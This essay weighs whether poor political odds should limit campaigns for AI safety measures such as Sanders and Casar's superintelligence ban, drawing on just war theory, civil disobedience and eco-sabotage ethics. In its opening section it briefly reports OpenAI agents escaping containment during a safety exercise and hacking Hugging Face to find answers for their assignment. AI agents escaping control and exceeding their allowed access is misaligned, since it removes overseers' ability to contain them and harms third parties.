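# Should the likelihood of success limit which AI safety measures people campaign for?

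## What does it mean for the odds of success to limit what people campaign for?

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives in the US Congress, presented a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Associated Press wrote in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), a story published by Fortune, that the bill "faces long odds". Republicans controlled Congress, and its members had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Sanders and Casar went ahead anyway, with endorsements from employees of several leading AI companies. Even people who share their fears disagree about whether long odds are a reason not to campaign for such a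 measure.

People who want advanced AI slowed or stopped worry most that its makers will lose control of it. A system more capable than the people who built it might pursue aims nobody intended and resist correction. This worry became less abstract when, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts, over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. A slowdown would also give safety researchers and public institutions more time. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that both might fail to keep up if AI systems soon begin designing their own successors with little human input, as it said they might. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) made an early case for at least considering a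 slowdown, arguing that one response to a machine that might destroy humanity is not to build it.

### A ladder of demands

A campaign's demand is the policy or change that it asks for. Demands about advanced AI differ greatly in how tightly they would bind developers, and four of them form a rough ladder, here from the mildest to the most severe:

- Transparency rules oblige AI companies to publish how they assess and manage the gravest risks of their models, and usually to report serious incidents.
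- Licensing obliges a company to get a government's approval before it releases an advanced model or, in stricter versions, before it builds one.
- A conditional pause is a commitment to stop development only if a stated danger sign or condition is met.
- A worldwide halt is an enforced stop, across countries, to the development of the most advanced AI.

More demanding measures are less likely to be adopted, though the picture changes quickly. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that California, New York and Illinois already have transparency laws. Licensing was only a proposal in 2023, when Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated models. By mid-2026 something close to it existed in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of its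 GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request and released them broadly only after the administration agreed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write such approval into law. The conditional pause has also had advocates. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all the leading developers pause certain work if tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. No treaty provides for a worldwide halt.

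The rungs also overlap. A licensing office that never approved anything would amount to a halt, and so would a conditional pause whose condition had already been met. Sanders and Casar combine several rungs in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and add a policy of seeking agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. A week earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for much less. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called the risks of advanced AI "plausibly existential" and requested binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, which would fall somewhere between transparency rules and licensing.

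### Four things that low odds might count against

Someone who calls a demand hopeless may be trying to discourage people from believing the measure is needed, saying so, spending effort on it, or using harmful tactics to get it. An argument that works against one of these may fail against another.

The number of Senate votes for a halt is poor evidence of whether the world needs one, because that depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and on what else could contain the danger. But political odds are relevant to beliefs about what a single country should do, because those depend on how other countries will respond. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. Lifland would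 have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In that plan, what the country should do next depends on the chance of a deal, but whether a deal would be good does not.

The odds of success can limit what people say publicly without changing what they believe. Leahy and Gabe, who discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, complain that too many of them think it would be great to stop progress towards human-level AI but consider it infeasible. These people fear that if they proposed something extreme, they would lose their hearing on feasible proposals, so they ask only for what seems feasible, while avoiding outright lies. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a modest request reflects all that the speaker wants. For example, the groups behind the September letter described their requests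 as a minimum, which is consistent with a signatory privately wanting a halt or not wanting one.

People can favor many safety measures at once, but the staff time, donations and legislators' goodwill they use to campaign for a ban are not available for a licensing bill. Anyone choosing between the two therefore has some reason to ask how likely each is to pass.

A campaign can press its demand through tactics ranging from lobbying and marching to disruption and law-breaking. Some tactics harm people who never agreed to it, such as drivers stuck behind a blocked road, and if the campaign achieves nothing, that harm serves no purpose. Under the success condition, a rule from the ethics of war, a harmful act done for a good end is justified only if it has a reasonable prospect of achieving that end. Introducing a bill in Congress, as Sanders did, imposes no comparable harm, so the rule applies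 much less to him than to a protester who blocks the gates of a data centre.

### "It will not happen" and "it would be bad if it did"

Many critics of a halt hold both of these objections and often state them together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he does want to slow it down. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Other critics argue that a pause would confine safety researchers to weaker models, that computing hardware would keep improving and cause a sudden jump in AI ability when the pause ended, or that policing a worldwide ban would concentrate power dangerously.

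Most of these would be reasons against a halt even if it were certain to pass. They concern its merits, and someone who accepts them has no need to ask about the odds. The prediction is a separate claim, and people can make it about measures they would welcome. Its bluntest version came from the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Asked about a slowdown in June 2026, Giansiracusa called it "literally impossible" and put the chance at zero, on the ground that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. (He also saw little cause for concern, so he too had a second objection in reserve.)

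Ordinary phrases can blur the line between whether a technology can be stopped and whether it should be. The essay *We can prevent progress* objects to the slogan that nobody can prevent progress, because "progress" usually means that things are getting better. People who use the slogan to argue that a technology is unstoppable therefore also imply, without argument, that stopping it would be wrong.

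Objections to a measure's odds and objections to its merits nonetheless affect each other. The odds are low partly because powerful people object to the merits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the week of the bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His judgement about what is good for the United States also affects the bill's chances, and persuasion might change it.

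Low odds of success can also matter because of partial results. A campaign for a worldwide halt might win a halt in only one country, and a critic can think this would be worse than no halt, since rivals would carry on. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. They predict that other countries will not join, and the low odds of a worldwide halt matter to them because they object to the partial halt they expect instead.

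"Infeasible" can mean that the people in charge lack the means to do something, or that they lack the will. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* maintains that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation, which would make will the main obstacle within the US. Internationally, the means are also in doubt. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, describes a coordinated pause as an extremely complex exercise in arms control. Leading companies in several countries would have to accept the same limits, and each would need credible evidence that the others had complied.

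### What counts as success

When the Associated Press gave the ban bill long odds, it meant that Congress was unlikely to pass it. Full adoption is the most demanding definition of success.

Partial adoption of a safety measure is easier to win than full adoption, but its effect is harder to measure. On 30 November 2026, less than six months after Giansiracusa's "zero chance" prediction, Anthropic said that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. One company's delay does not refute a prediction about the whole industry, and its effect may be small. Lifland's group puts the delay at six weeks and estimates that it would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by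 a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The group thought more highly of an experimental rule that Anthropic adopted at the same time, which requires a 14-day wait before a new model may help to develop later ones. It estimates that the rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the coming acceleration. Campaigners who count both measures as partial victories should also report how small the estimated delays are.

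A campaign can also succeed by changing what people discuss. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said of superintelligence (quoted in Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). When Sanders first announced the bill, Axios wrote that even if the effort goes nowhere, it shows he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. By December, Hashim and colleagues could point to three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, and they called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It is unclear how much of that shift any campaign caused, since alarming incidents and new models were changing minds in the same months.

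Finally, a campaign may leave a government readier for a later crisis. Bullock makes this case for the Great American AI Act, a draft bill on transparency and auditing that stops far short of a halt. He argues that even if the Commerce Department enforced it badly at first, the government would already have the legal authority when the political will arrived. Regulators cannot acquire expertise in days or even months. As an example of unreadiness, Bullock cites June 2026, when the administration, alarmed by the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model, used export controls designed for other purposes and in effect forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. If success includes this kind of readiness, drafting a bill can prove useful even if the bill fails for years, provided that someone revives its text at the right moment.

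A campaign may have a tiny chance of getting its measure fully adopted but a fair chance of changing the discussion, so a statement of its odds means little until the speaker says which result they mean. Loose definitions of success are also a risk for campaigners. If any news coverage counts as a shift in discussion, almost any campaign can claim success, and the claim means little. Campaigners can avoid this by naming the result they want, and a date for it, beforehand.

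Estimates of the odds also go out of date. Six weeks after the bill appeared, voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress (Landers, 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*). From January 2027, one of the reasons for the Associated Press's estimate will no longer apply. However, Trump will still have his veto, and Democratic control does not mean that most members support a ban. The main Democratic bills of December propose audits, licensing and limits on the pace of development.

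### Three possible answers

One answer is that the odds set a strict limit, so people should not campaign for a measure whose likelihood of success is below some level, however good the measure would be. The success condition has this form. Political realists, who hold that politics has its own standards, might support something similar because they object to moralism, the treatment of politics as the application of moral principles settled beforehand. Anyone who proposes such a limit has to say where it lies and which meaning of success it uses. They also have to explain why a demand just below the line is forbidden when one just above it is fine.

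On a looser view, the odds are one factor among several, weighed against the size of the possible gain, the resources the campaign uses and the harm it does to others. A slim chance can then justify a lot of work if the stakes are high enough, and supporters of the ban bill believe the stakes include human survival. This makes critics uneasy, because high enough stakes seem able to justify almost any campaign, however unlikely it is to succeed.

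One could also hold that the odds are irrelevant for some acts. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the ban, stating that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If Scholz believes this, honesty may be reason enough to say it, whatever Congress does. Defenders of this view have to explain which acts it covers, because few people would extend it to acts that hurt bystanders.

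A person may treat the odds of success differently for different decisions. They might reject harmful tactics unless success is likely enough, weigh the odds when deciding how to spend money and time, and ignore the odds when deciding what to believe. Two people could agree that the ban bill would be a good law and had a one-in-fifty chance of passing, but still disagree about whether to speak for it, raise money for it or break the law for it.

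## Why does just war theory require a reasonable prospect of success?

Just war theory is a body of moral thought, developed over many centuries, about when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. Modern versions usually set six conditions for going to war. The state must have a just cause, such as defending itself against invasion, and a legitimate authority must make the decision. The state must act with the right intention and only as a last resort. The war must be proportionate, meaning that its harm must not outweigh the good that leaders can expect from it. Finally, the war must have a reasonable prospect of success, so a country that meets the other five conditions would still do wrong by fighting if it would probably lose.

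### How advice became a condition

Augustine and Aquinas, the main early Christian authorities on just war, did not require a reasonable prospect of success. Political Theology Network's *The Ethics of a Just, Protracted War* traces the requirement to two Spanish theologians of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez. They worried that a war begun for good reasons could turn into a long, futile cycle of revenge, which would violate charity.

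The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took up a similar worry in 1625, in a chapter whose English title is *Precautions Against Rashly Engaging in War, Even Upon Just Grounds*. One of its topics is "Forbearance prudent in inferior powers", so he plainly had weak states in mind. But he remarked that the subject hardly belonged in a treatise on the rights of war. He included it to correct the mistaken belief that anyone with a right to fight should do so. On Grotius's view, a weak state that fought a strong one might be unwise without exceeding its rights.

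The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, first issued in 1992, is stricter. It lists "serious prospects of success" among the conditions that a defensive war must meet "at one and the same time". The American bishops had been less strict in a 1983 pastoral letter. They wanted to rule out hopeless resistance but added that "defense of key values, even against great odds, may be a 'proportionate' witness".

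Writers still disagree about whether the condition is advice or a requirement. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, describes two camps. Revisionists, who judge wars by the same moral standards as violence between individuals, treat the condition as binding. Traditionalists ask leaders to consider the odds but let a strong enough cause override them. International law does not include the condition. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack without mentioning the odds of success. Joustra (2024), in *Making Sense of “Likelihood of Success” in the Just War Tradition*, introduced a set of specialist essays on the condition and sorted the contributors into reformers and rejectors. None of them defended it as a rule that could stand on its own.

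### Why have the rule at all?

The plainest reason is that a war that achieves nothing kills people for nothing. McInerney, in *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, calls this gratuitous harm and counts it as a wrong done partly by the leader who chose to fight. Some theorists regard the rule as mere prudence, but Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, replies that going to war without a realistic chance is suicidal towards one's own side and homicidal towards the other. Prudence might be reason enough to avoid the first, but killing enemy soldiers and civilians for no result is a moral matter.

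The rationale that fighting would be pointless works best when the chance of success is zero. Few wars are that hopeless, and a war with a one-in-ten chance is not pointless in the same sense. Ruling out wars with a slim chance therefore requires a further reason.

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, explains the requirement in terms of political authority. Like most people, Uniacke thinks that someone attacked in the street may fight back even if the attacker is far stronger. But that victim is choosing for himself, while a government that decides to resist an invasion is choosing for millions of others. On this account, political leaders are in something like the position of a trustee, who does wrong if he bets a client's savings on a long shot, even if he would be free to bet his own money that way.

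Lang (2024) adds in *Against the Odds* that soldiers fight under orders and that their lives are worth as much as those of the citizens they protect. Commanders may expose them to danger, since danger is part of a soldier's job, but may not waste their lives.

In Neilsen's account, Helen Frowe, a leading revisionist, holds that the success condition also applies to individuals, because it would be wrong to put up a futile defence that exposed bystanders to serious harm. If a man's hopeless stand against a gang would get his neighbours killed, Frowe condemns it because it is futile and harms others. Uniacke can condemn it too, since proportionality limits personal self-defence, without needing a separate rule about success. They disagree about whether the rule comes from holding office or from endangering others, and the answer determines whether it could apply to protest or sabotage.

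If the requirement rests on authority over others, their agreement ought to matter. Neilsen emphasizes the Ukrainians who volunteered to fight, and asks whether a population may decide for itself to resist against the odds. McInerney also thinks informed popular support is important when a war cannot stop the invader. But such support rarely settles the question, because consent can lower the bar only for the people who give it. Ukraine also drafted men who had not volunteered, and children and enemy conscripts have no say in the decision.

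Harbour (2011) offers another rationale in *Reasonable probability of success as a moral criterion*, arguing that the success condition requires decision-makers to accept moral responsibility for the costs of possible failure, which no other just-war condition does. A leader with a just cause can easily blame the aggressor for every death. Lang warns against this because, although the aggressor is guilty whatever happens next, the victim's government still has a choice to make, and that choice affects who lives and who dies. Harbour's rationale makes leaders consider that choice more carefully, but it does not specify how good the odds must be.

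### Does proportionality already count the odds?

Suppose that a war would save 200,000 lives if won, and would kill 10,000 people whether won or lost. With a 10% chance of winning, the expected number of lives saved is 0.10 × 200,000, or 20,000. That is twice the number killed, so the war passes the test of proportionality on expected lives. With a 4% chance, it would save only 8,000 lives in expectation, and it fails the test. The break-even chance of winning is the number of people killed divided by the number of lives a victory would save, here 5%.

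Since proportionality already takes the odds into account, it is unclear what the success condition adds. A separate rule that no one may fight with less than a 25% chance of success would change nothing at 4%, where proportionality already forbids the war, or at 40%, where both rules allow it. It would matter only between 5% and 25%, where it would forbid wars that, on average, save more lives than they take. The larger the stakes, the more such wars it would forbid. If victory would save two million people, the break-even point drops to 0.5%, and the rule would forbid wars worth fighting at any chance between 0.5% and 25%.

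One defence of a separate minimum chance of success is that the average outcome differs from the usual one. At a 10% chance of success, nine wars out of ten end with 10,000 people dead and nobody saved. Those dead gain nothing from the tenth war, and if Uniacke is right about leaders' duties, a government may not risk its citizens' lives in a war it expects to lose. This argument has some force, but anyone who accepts it must be willing to let many people die to avoid probably wasting fewer lives.

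Another defence is that leaders misjudge their chances. In the example, a leader who believes the odds are 10% when they are 4% will start a disproportionate war in good faith. A minimum well above the break-even point provides a safety margin. Neilsen notes that Putin was far too optimistic before invading Ukraine, and such leaders are common enough to justify the precaution. But leaders can also underestimate their chances, and then the margin rules out a war that was worth fighting.

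The overlap can be avoided by keeping the odds out of proportionality, so that one test measures the stakes and the other the odds. The Catechism can be read this way, because its proportionality clause compares the evils of war with "the evil to be eliminated", as though the war would certainly eliminate it. But the odds and the stakes still have to be weighed against each other at some point, because a war can pass both tests and be expected to do more harm than good. If the minimum chance of success is 5%, a war that would kill 10,000 people and has a 6% chance of saving 20,000 passes both tests, yet it would be expected to save only 1,200.

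McGraw (2024), in *From Likelihood of Success to Likely Consequences*, objects that the condition seems to add little to the obvious advice not to start a war one will probably lose. He proposes considering likely consequences instead, including those of doing nothing. Suppose the invaders would have killed 8,000 of the 10,000 anyway during an occupation. Fighting then causes only 2,000 additional deaths, so the break-even chance of success falls to 1%, and the war with a 4% chance becomes proportionate.

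The example is also too simple because it counts only lives. Lang discusses the problem of bloodless invasion, in which an aggressor will kill nobody if the victim state gives up its independence. Resistance would then cause deaths and prevent none. Lang asks whether political independence is worth killing for, given that people may not kill a thief to keep a sandwich, and probably may not kill to cast a vote in a single election. He leans towards yes, for three reasons. An aggressor willing to slaughter resisters cannot be trusted to behave well once in control. Permanent domination takes away people's self-respect as well as their votes. And a victim may at least resist a little; if the aggressor responds with deadly force, the victim is then defending his life. Lang still admits that philosophers have no formula for comparing independence with lives, so judging the benefits of fighting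 a real war is partly a matter of judgement.

### What "reasonable" and "success" mean

No theorist has set a percentage for a reasonable prospect of success. Lang takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low", or a fighting chance. Harbour prefers "probability" to "hope" or "chance" because nearly every situation offers some hope, and the stricter term requires better evidence. Buzar (2024), in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, retells Harbour's example that a storm helped wreck the Spanish Armada in 1588, but the British would have been foolish to count on another against a German invasion in 1940.

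Better evidence about a war's prospects may not exist. The political scientist Morkevičius would abandon the condition, partly because forecasting wars is "fiendishly difficult" and few theorists know enough to do it. She thinks the language of likelihood makes a matter of skilled judgement sound scientific. The odds can also change quickly, because a weak state can find help. Eckert's example is Sierra Leone, where by 1995 rebels had come within twenty kilometres of the capital. The government then hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, which drove the rebels back and forced them to negotiate. After the company left, the fighting resumed, and within months the elected government had fallen. An estimate made at any of these points would have been misleading a year later.

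"Success" can be interpreted even more broadly. Eckert equates it in practice with military victory, reasoning that if a state could get what it wanted without beating the enemy, war would not be its last resort. Harbour would also count morally defensible aims that a state can achieve without victory, which might include holding out long enough to get better terms or inflicting enough losses to deter the invader from trying again.

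McInerney discusses the hard case of Belgium in August 1914. When Germany demanded free passage for its army, the Belgian chief of staff told the Crown Council that Belgium's army could not halt the Germans alone. Belgium fought anyway. By McInerney's account, its resistance delayed the Germans by only two days, and Belgium suffered 5,000 civilian casualties that month and about 30,000 over the war, while more than a million people fled abroad. Yet most commentators think Belgium was entitled to fight.

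McInerney's solution is that resistance can defend other people even when it cannot save the country that resists. It may damage the aggressor's army, show future aggressors that conquest brings heavy losses, and strengthen the shared expectation that borders will be respected. These are all effects on others, whereas Daniel Statman defends the Warsaw ghetto uprising on the grounds of the resisters' own honour.

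The evidence that Belgium achieved any of this is thin. Germany continued its invasion of France and attacked Belgium again 26 years later. McInerney concedes that nobody can verify deterrence, since nothing happens when it works, but holds that it is enough if Belgium's leaders reasonably believed resistance would deter. The sources suggest that they did, but not conclusively. One party leader told the Council that yielding would betray Belgium's duty to Europe, but a sense of duty is not the same as an expectation that resistance would deter anyone. The evidence for popular support comes largely from patriotic books that Belgians wrote during the war.

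Loose definitions of success are as risky for states as for campaigners. Neilsen acknowledges that if a frozen conflict, a weakened enemy or a stronger alliance can all count as success, someone can claim success after almost any war. McInerney guards against this by keeping proportionality as a separate test and by excluding wars that could have no deterrent effect, for example because too few other states would notice them.

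### Ukraine in February 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, most analysts expected Kyiv to fall within days. Two days later foreign leaders were offering to evacuate President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Neilsen concludes that on the usual reading of the condition, Ukraine had no foreseeable prospect of success, so a revisionist who trusted the forecasts would have had to call its self-defence wrong. Some writers argued on these grounds that Ukraine should sue for peace; Patheos' *Just Wars & the Possibility of Success* names R. R. Reno, editor of the religious journal First Things, as one of them.

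Ukraine's survival does not show that the forecasters were unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A stronger criticism is that they left out factors they could have considered. Neilsen lists morale, leadership, civilian support and the chance of foreign help, none of which appears in a comparison of tanks. Jakub Grygiel, in Public Discourse (2023), points out that Ukraine's leaders, unlike the analysts, judged that they could blunt the attack. Ukraine may have met the condition on the first day if "reasonable" refers to its leaders' own careful judgement, but not if it refers to the consensus of outside experts.

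Foreign help complicates the case of Ukraine, because it came partly in response to the resistance. Neilsen counts $75 billion of American aid in the first year, most of which would not have gone to a government in exile. Fighting improved Ukraine's odds, so an estimate that ignored its effect on allies was bound to be too low. But a weak state can also count on help that never comes. In 416 BC the islanders of Melos refused to submit to Athens, trusting that the gods and their Spartan kin would save them. The Spartans did not come, and the Athenians destroyed the city. Buzar thinks that the Melian leaders failed their people, who would have lost their independence in foreign affairs by surrendering, but not their lives.

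Lang finds no principled barrier to Ukraine's resistance, even against the odds, but he thinks a state should not take decisions that will predictably lead to mass slaughter unless it suspects that it faces enslavement or mass killing anyway. He also gives some weight to ordinary people's support, as long as they know the odds. Buzar goes further when a state's survival is at stake, and holds that the success condition then does not apply at all. He thinks Ukraine would have had the right to fight in 2022 even if the pessimists had been correct, but that the condition applied again once its survival looked secure. Writing in 2024, he doubted that Ukraine could regain its pre-2014 borders by force in the foreseeable future, and thought its leaders might therefore have a duty to negotiate.

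Dropping the success requirement whenever survival is in question looks arbitrary, since those are the wars in which the most people may die. McGraw's comparison with inaction better explains why a smaller chance of success is enough for a people facing destruction, because they have less to lose by fighting. It also explains why the odds matter more later in a war, when a truce would leave most of the country alive and free.

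### Does the condition favour strong aggressors?

If a victim may fight only with a decent chance of winning, an aggressor can make resistance wrong by becoming strong enough. Lang worries that, under this condition, the bigger the bully, the less acceptable it is to stand up to him. Neilsen adds that the condition rewards states for building up their arsenals, perhaps even with nuclear weapons, so that nobody can doubt their chances. *Just War Theory and Likelihood of Success* (Patterson and Joustra, 2025) collects essays on the related danger that the condition rules out almost any rebellion, since rebels usually start out weak.

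Lang replies that the condition does not favour the aggressor. An unjust invader has no right to fight, however good his chances are, and he remains to blame for whatever the victim decides. The condition applies only to the victim's leaders and concerns the soldiers and civilians who would die. Lang says that comparing the victim to a plucky underdog in a boxing match is misleading because it leaves those people out.

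That answers the charge that the condition condones bullying, but not the charge that it helps bullies, since a strong state that expects its neighbours to obey the condition can threaten them at less risk. McInerney's broader definition of success answers this second charge better. If surrender encourages further invasions, leaders should count preventing them among the goods that resistance can achieve when they judge their prospects. The stronger the aggressor, the more there may be to gain by resisting. This still doesn't justify every last stand. Neilsen, who would consider removing the condition from the decision to go to war, condemns sending soldiers to be mown down, as at the Nek, a ridge at Gallipoli where Australian troops charged Turkish trenches in 1915. She suggests moving the condition to the ethics of how armies fight.

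### The most defensible version

The condition is hardest to defend as a fixed minimum probability. In that form it either repeats what proportionality already requires or forbids wars that would save more people than they kill, and nobody can measure the odds finely enough to apply it. A better version requires anyone who commits other people to a serious risk to have evidence beforehand that fighting has a real chance of achieving a definite aim. They should state the aim in advance, and it can fall short of victory if it would be worth the harm. How good the chance must be depends on how much more harm fighting would cause than surrender, and on how many of the people at risk have agreed to it. If the aim changes, they must make the judgement again.

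Ukraine's decision to fight in February 2022 meets this standard. Its leaders had reason to think they could hold out, much of the population was willing to resist, and the likely alternative was the end of the state. Belgium's decision in 1914 is more doubtful. Its government knew it could not stop the German army, so the justification depends on whether it had good reason to expect that fighting and losing would protect anyone else.

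## Does a rule about waging war apply to political campaigns?

A government that fights against the odds sends soldiers to die under orders and kills people on the other side, while an advocacy group that lobbies against the odds uses its staff's time and its donors' money. The success condition applies to campaigning only where the reasons for applying it to war also hold. The four main reasons are that harm that achieves nothing is gratuitous, that leaders hold other people's lives in something like trust, that a futile defence can endanger bystanders, and that the condition makes the people who decide take responsibility for the consequences of failure.

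### Lobbying and lawful protest

These reasons have little force against a group that asks Congress for a halt to advanced AI. A meeting with a senator injures nobody, even if it fails. The idea of trust applies a little, because the group's directors spend donors' money. But donors may choose to back a long shot, and directors respect that choice if they are honest about the odds. Responsibility for failure applies best, because the same staff might have helped to pass a milder bill. That is a reason to think hard about strategy, but it does not make asking for a halt wrong.

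Lawful protest can still do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a legal strike by ambulance workers that has worse consequences than minor vandalism. According to *Protest, Law, Repression, and the Limits of Disobedience* (2026), philosophers have paid such cases too little attention because the best-known work on protest has concentrated on law-breaking and played down strikes, boycotts and mass street protests. Suppose that technicians at a cloud-computing company strike legally and hospitals lose access to their records for a day. The strikers owe the patients a better account of what the strike could achieve than trespassers in the company's lobby would owe anyone. The success condition applies when a protest harms other people, and whether the protest is legal is only a rough guide to whether it does.

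### Breaking the law in public

The standard account of civil disobedience comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his main work, defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Rawls sets three conditions for justified disobedience in a more or less just democracy. The protest should target a clear and serious injustice, such as denying a minority the vote. Ordinary appeals to the majority must have failed. If many groups have equally good claims, they may have to coordinate so that their combined disobedience does not damage a just constitution. A group that meets these conditions has a right to disobey, though the possibility of injury to innocent third parties must also be considered. Rawls then asks whether using the right would be "wise or prudent".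 People can act within their rights and still act unwisely, for instance if all they do is provoke harsh retaliation.

Rawls therefore treats the odds of success much as Grotius did in 1625, as a matter of advice for someone who already has the right to act. This makes sense if the main person at risk is the protester, who accepts arrest and punishment. Rawls also requires that ordinary appeals have already failed, so poor prospects for lobbying are part of the case for breaking the law.

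The odds of success do matter indirectly, because on the encyclopedia's reading Rawls requires a clear injustice partly so that the protest can persuade the majority. This is a difficulty for AI campaigners, because Rawls leaves disputes that depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" to ordinary politics, and experts dispute the forecast that advanced AI could escape human control. He would probably have doubted the case for a sit-in at an AI company even if the sit-in was likely to work. Ronald Dworkin had similar doubts about anti-nuclear protests, to the extent that they depended on judgements of policy. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy. He seems right that a policy which might kill everyone is also a matter of justice, but that does not settle whether the forecast is true.

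Other writers do make the odds a condition of civil disobedience. According to the encyclopedia, they argue that it divides society and encourages others to break the law, so only a high probability of positive change can justify it. This is a stricter condition than the one in just war theory, which requires only a reasonable prospect of success. Critics doubt that disobedience has these effects, or that the effects would always be bad. They add that it can seem most justified when the situation looks hopeless and the government has stopped listening, and that it can bring relief even when the law stays the same, as when people delay loggers by hugging trees.

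Woojin Lim's *The Success Condition for Protests* (Oxford Political Review, 2020) names this view and surveys the debate. In Lim's formulation, a protest is justified only if its chance of achieving its ends is high enough to make the risks it imposes acceptable. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 57% of the time and violent ones 25%. Lim points out that the categories are rough, since some campaigns counted as nonviolent, including the struggle against apartheid, had violent wings, and success meant reaching the stated goal within about two years. Chenoweth later found that nonviolent campaigns have succeeded much less often since 2010. The philosopher Candice Delmas objects to the condition for a different reason, arguing that an act can benefit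 people whether or not it leads to reform.

Some defenders of the condition hold a stronger version that rules out all ineffective protest. It would forbid a silent vigil outside an AI company, which puts no one at risk and so does not need success to excuse it. A blocked road is different because the drivers who miss a shift or a medical appointment never agreed to take part. Whatever the evidence on how often disruption works, the protesters should be able to give those drivers a plausible account of what the blockage might achieve. A modest account is enough for a few hours' delay, but delaying an ambulance would need a far better one, and the organisers should plan so that no ambulance gets stuck.

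### Destroying property

*Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson, 2024) applies the just-war conditions to sabotage. Manson argues that, just as people may destroy an attacker's weapon in self-defence, they may sometimes damage property to prevent environmental harm. On this view, saboteurs need a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality and necessity, and must never target people. Manson requires a reasonable chance of success because sabotage is a form of defence, and "futile defense is no defense at all".

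The main test case is the Dakota Access Pipeline in the United States, which two activists, Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, damaged in 2017. Manson uses figures from the group Stop Fossil Fuels for illustration. The damage came to about $6 million, less than a sixth of 1% of the pipeline's budget, and insurance probably covered it. But the pair delayed the oil by about two months, roughly as long as a mass protest by thousands of people had, which held back 30 million barrels. Courts sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Manson concludes that the sabotage was justified if holding back that much oil saved lives and prevented suffering, and finds it plausible that it did. That claim is the weakest step in the argument, since oil that arrives two months late may still be burned.

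Manson's fallback is that an act need not succeed on its own if it is a necessary part of a promising strategy. In 2016, for example, activists shut off four pipelines from Canada, damaging little except chains, and planned to argue in court that they had prevented a greater harm. A judge in Minnesota acquitted the defendants in that state before they could present the argument. This fallback makes the condition much easier to meet, because someone can describe almost any act as one step in a longer plan. A saboteur who relies on it should at least be able to say what the other steps are and who will take them. Manson still criticises the Just Stop Oil activists who threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Their act defended nothing, and they could have predicted the backlash.

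Sabotage against AI companies would do worse on Manson's test than sabotage against a pipeline. Each tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air does a little good, so a climate saboteur can claim a small success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims. He thinks the remaining companies would buy the chips and carry on, so everyone would die slightly later. Campaigners who want more time for safety research may value delay more than he does. But damaging one company's property would cause only a small delay, which they would have to weigh against public hostility and new laws against protest. They would also have to show that lawful means had run out, which is hard to claim while legislators are introducing bills to ban superintelligence.

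Manson also has to answer the objection that saboteurs force their private morality on a democracy, and replies that they may appeal only to values that nobody may reject, such as the basic right to life. This reply works better for climate change, where the harm is well established, than for AI, where most of the dispute is about whether the harm will happen.

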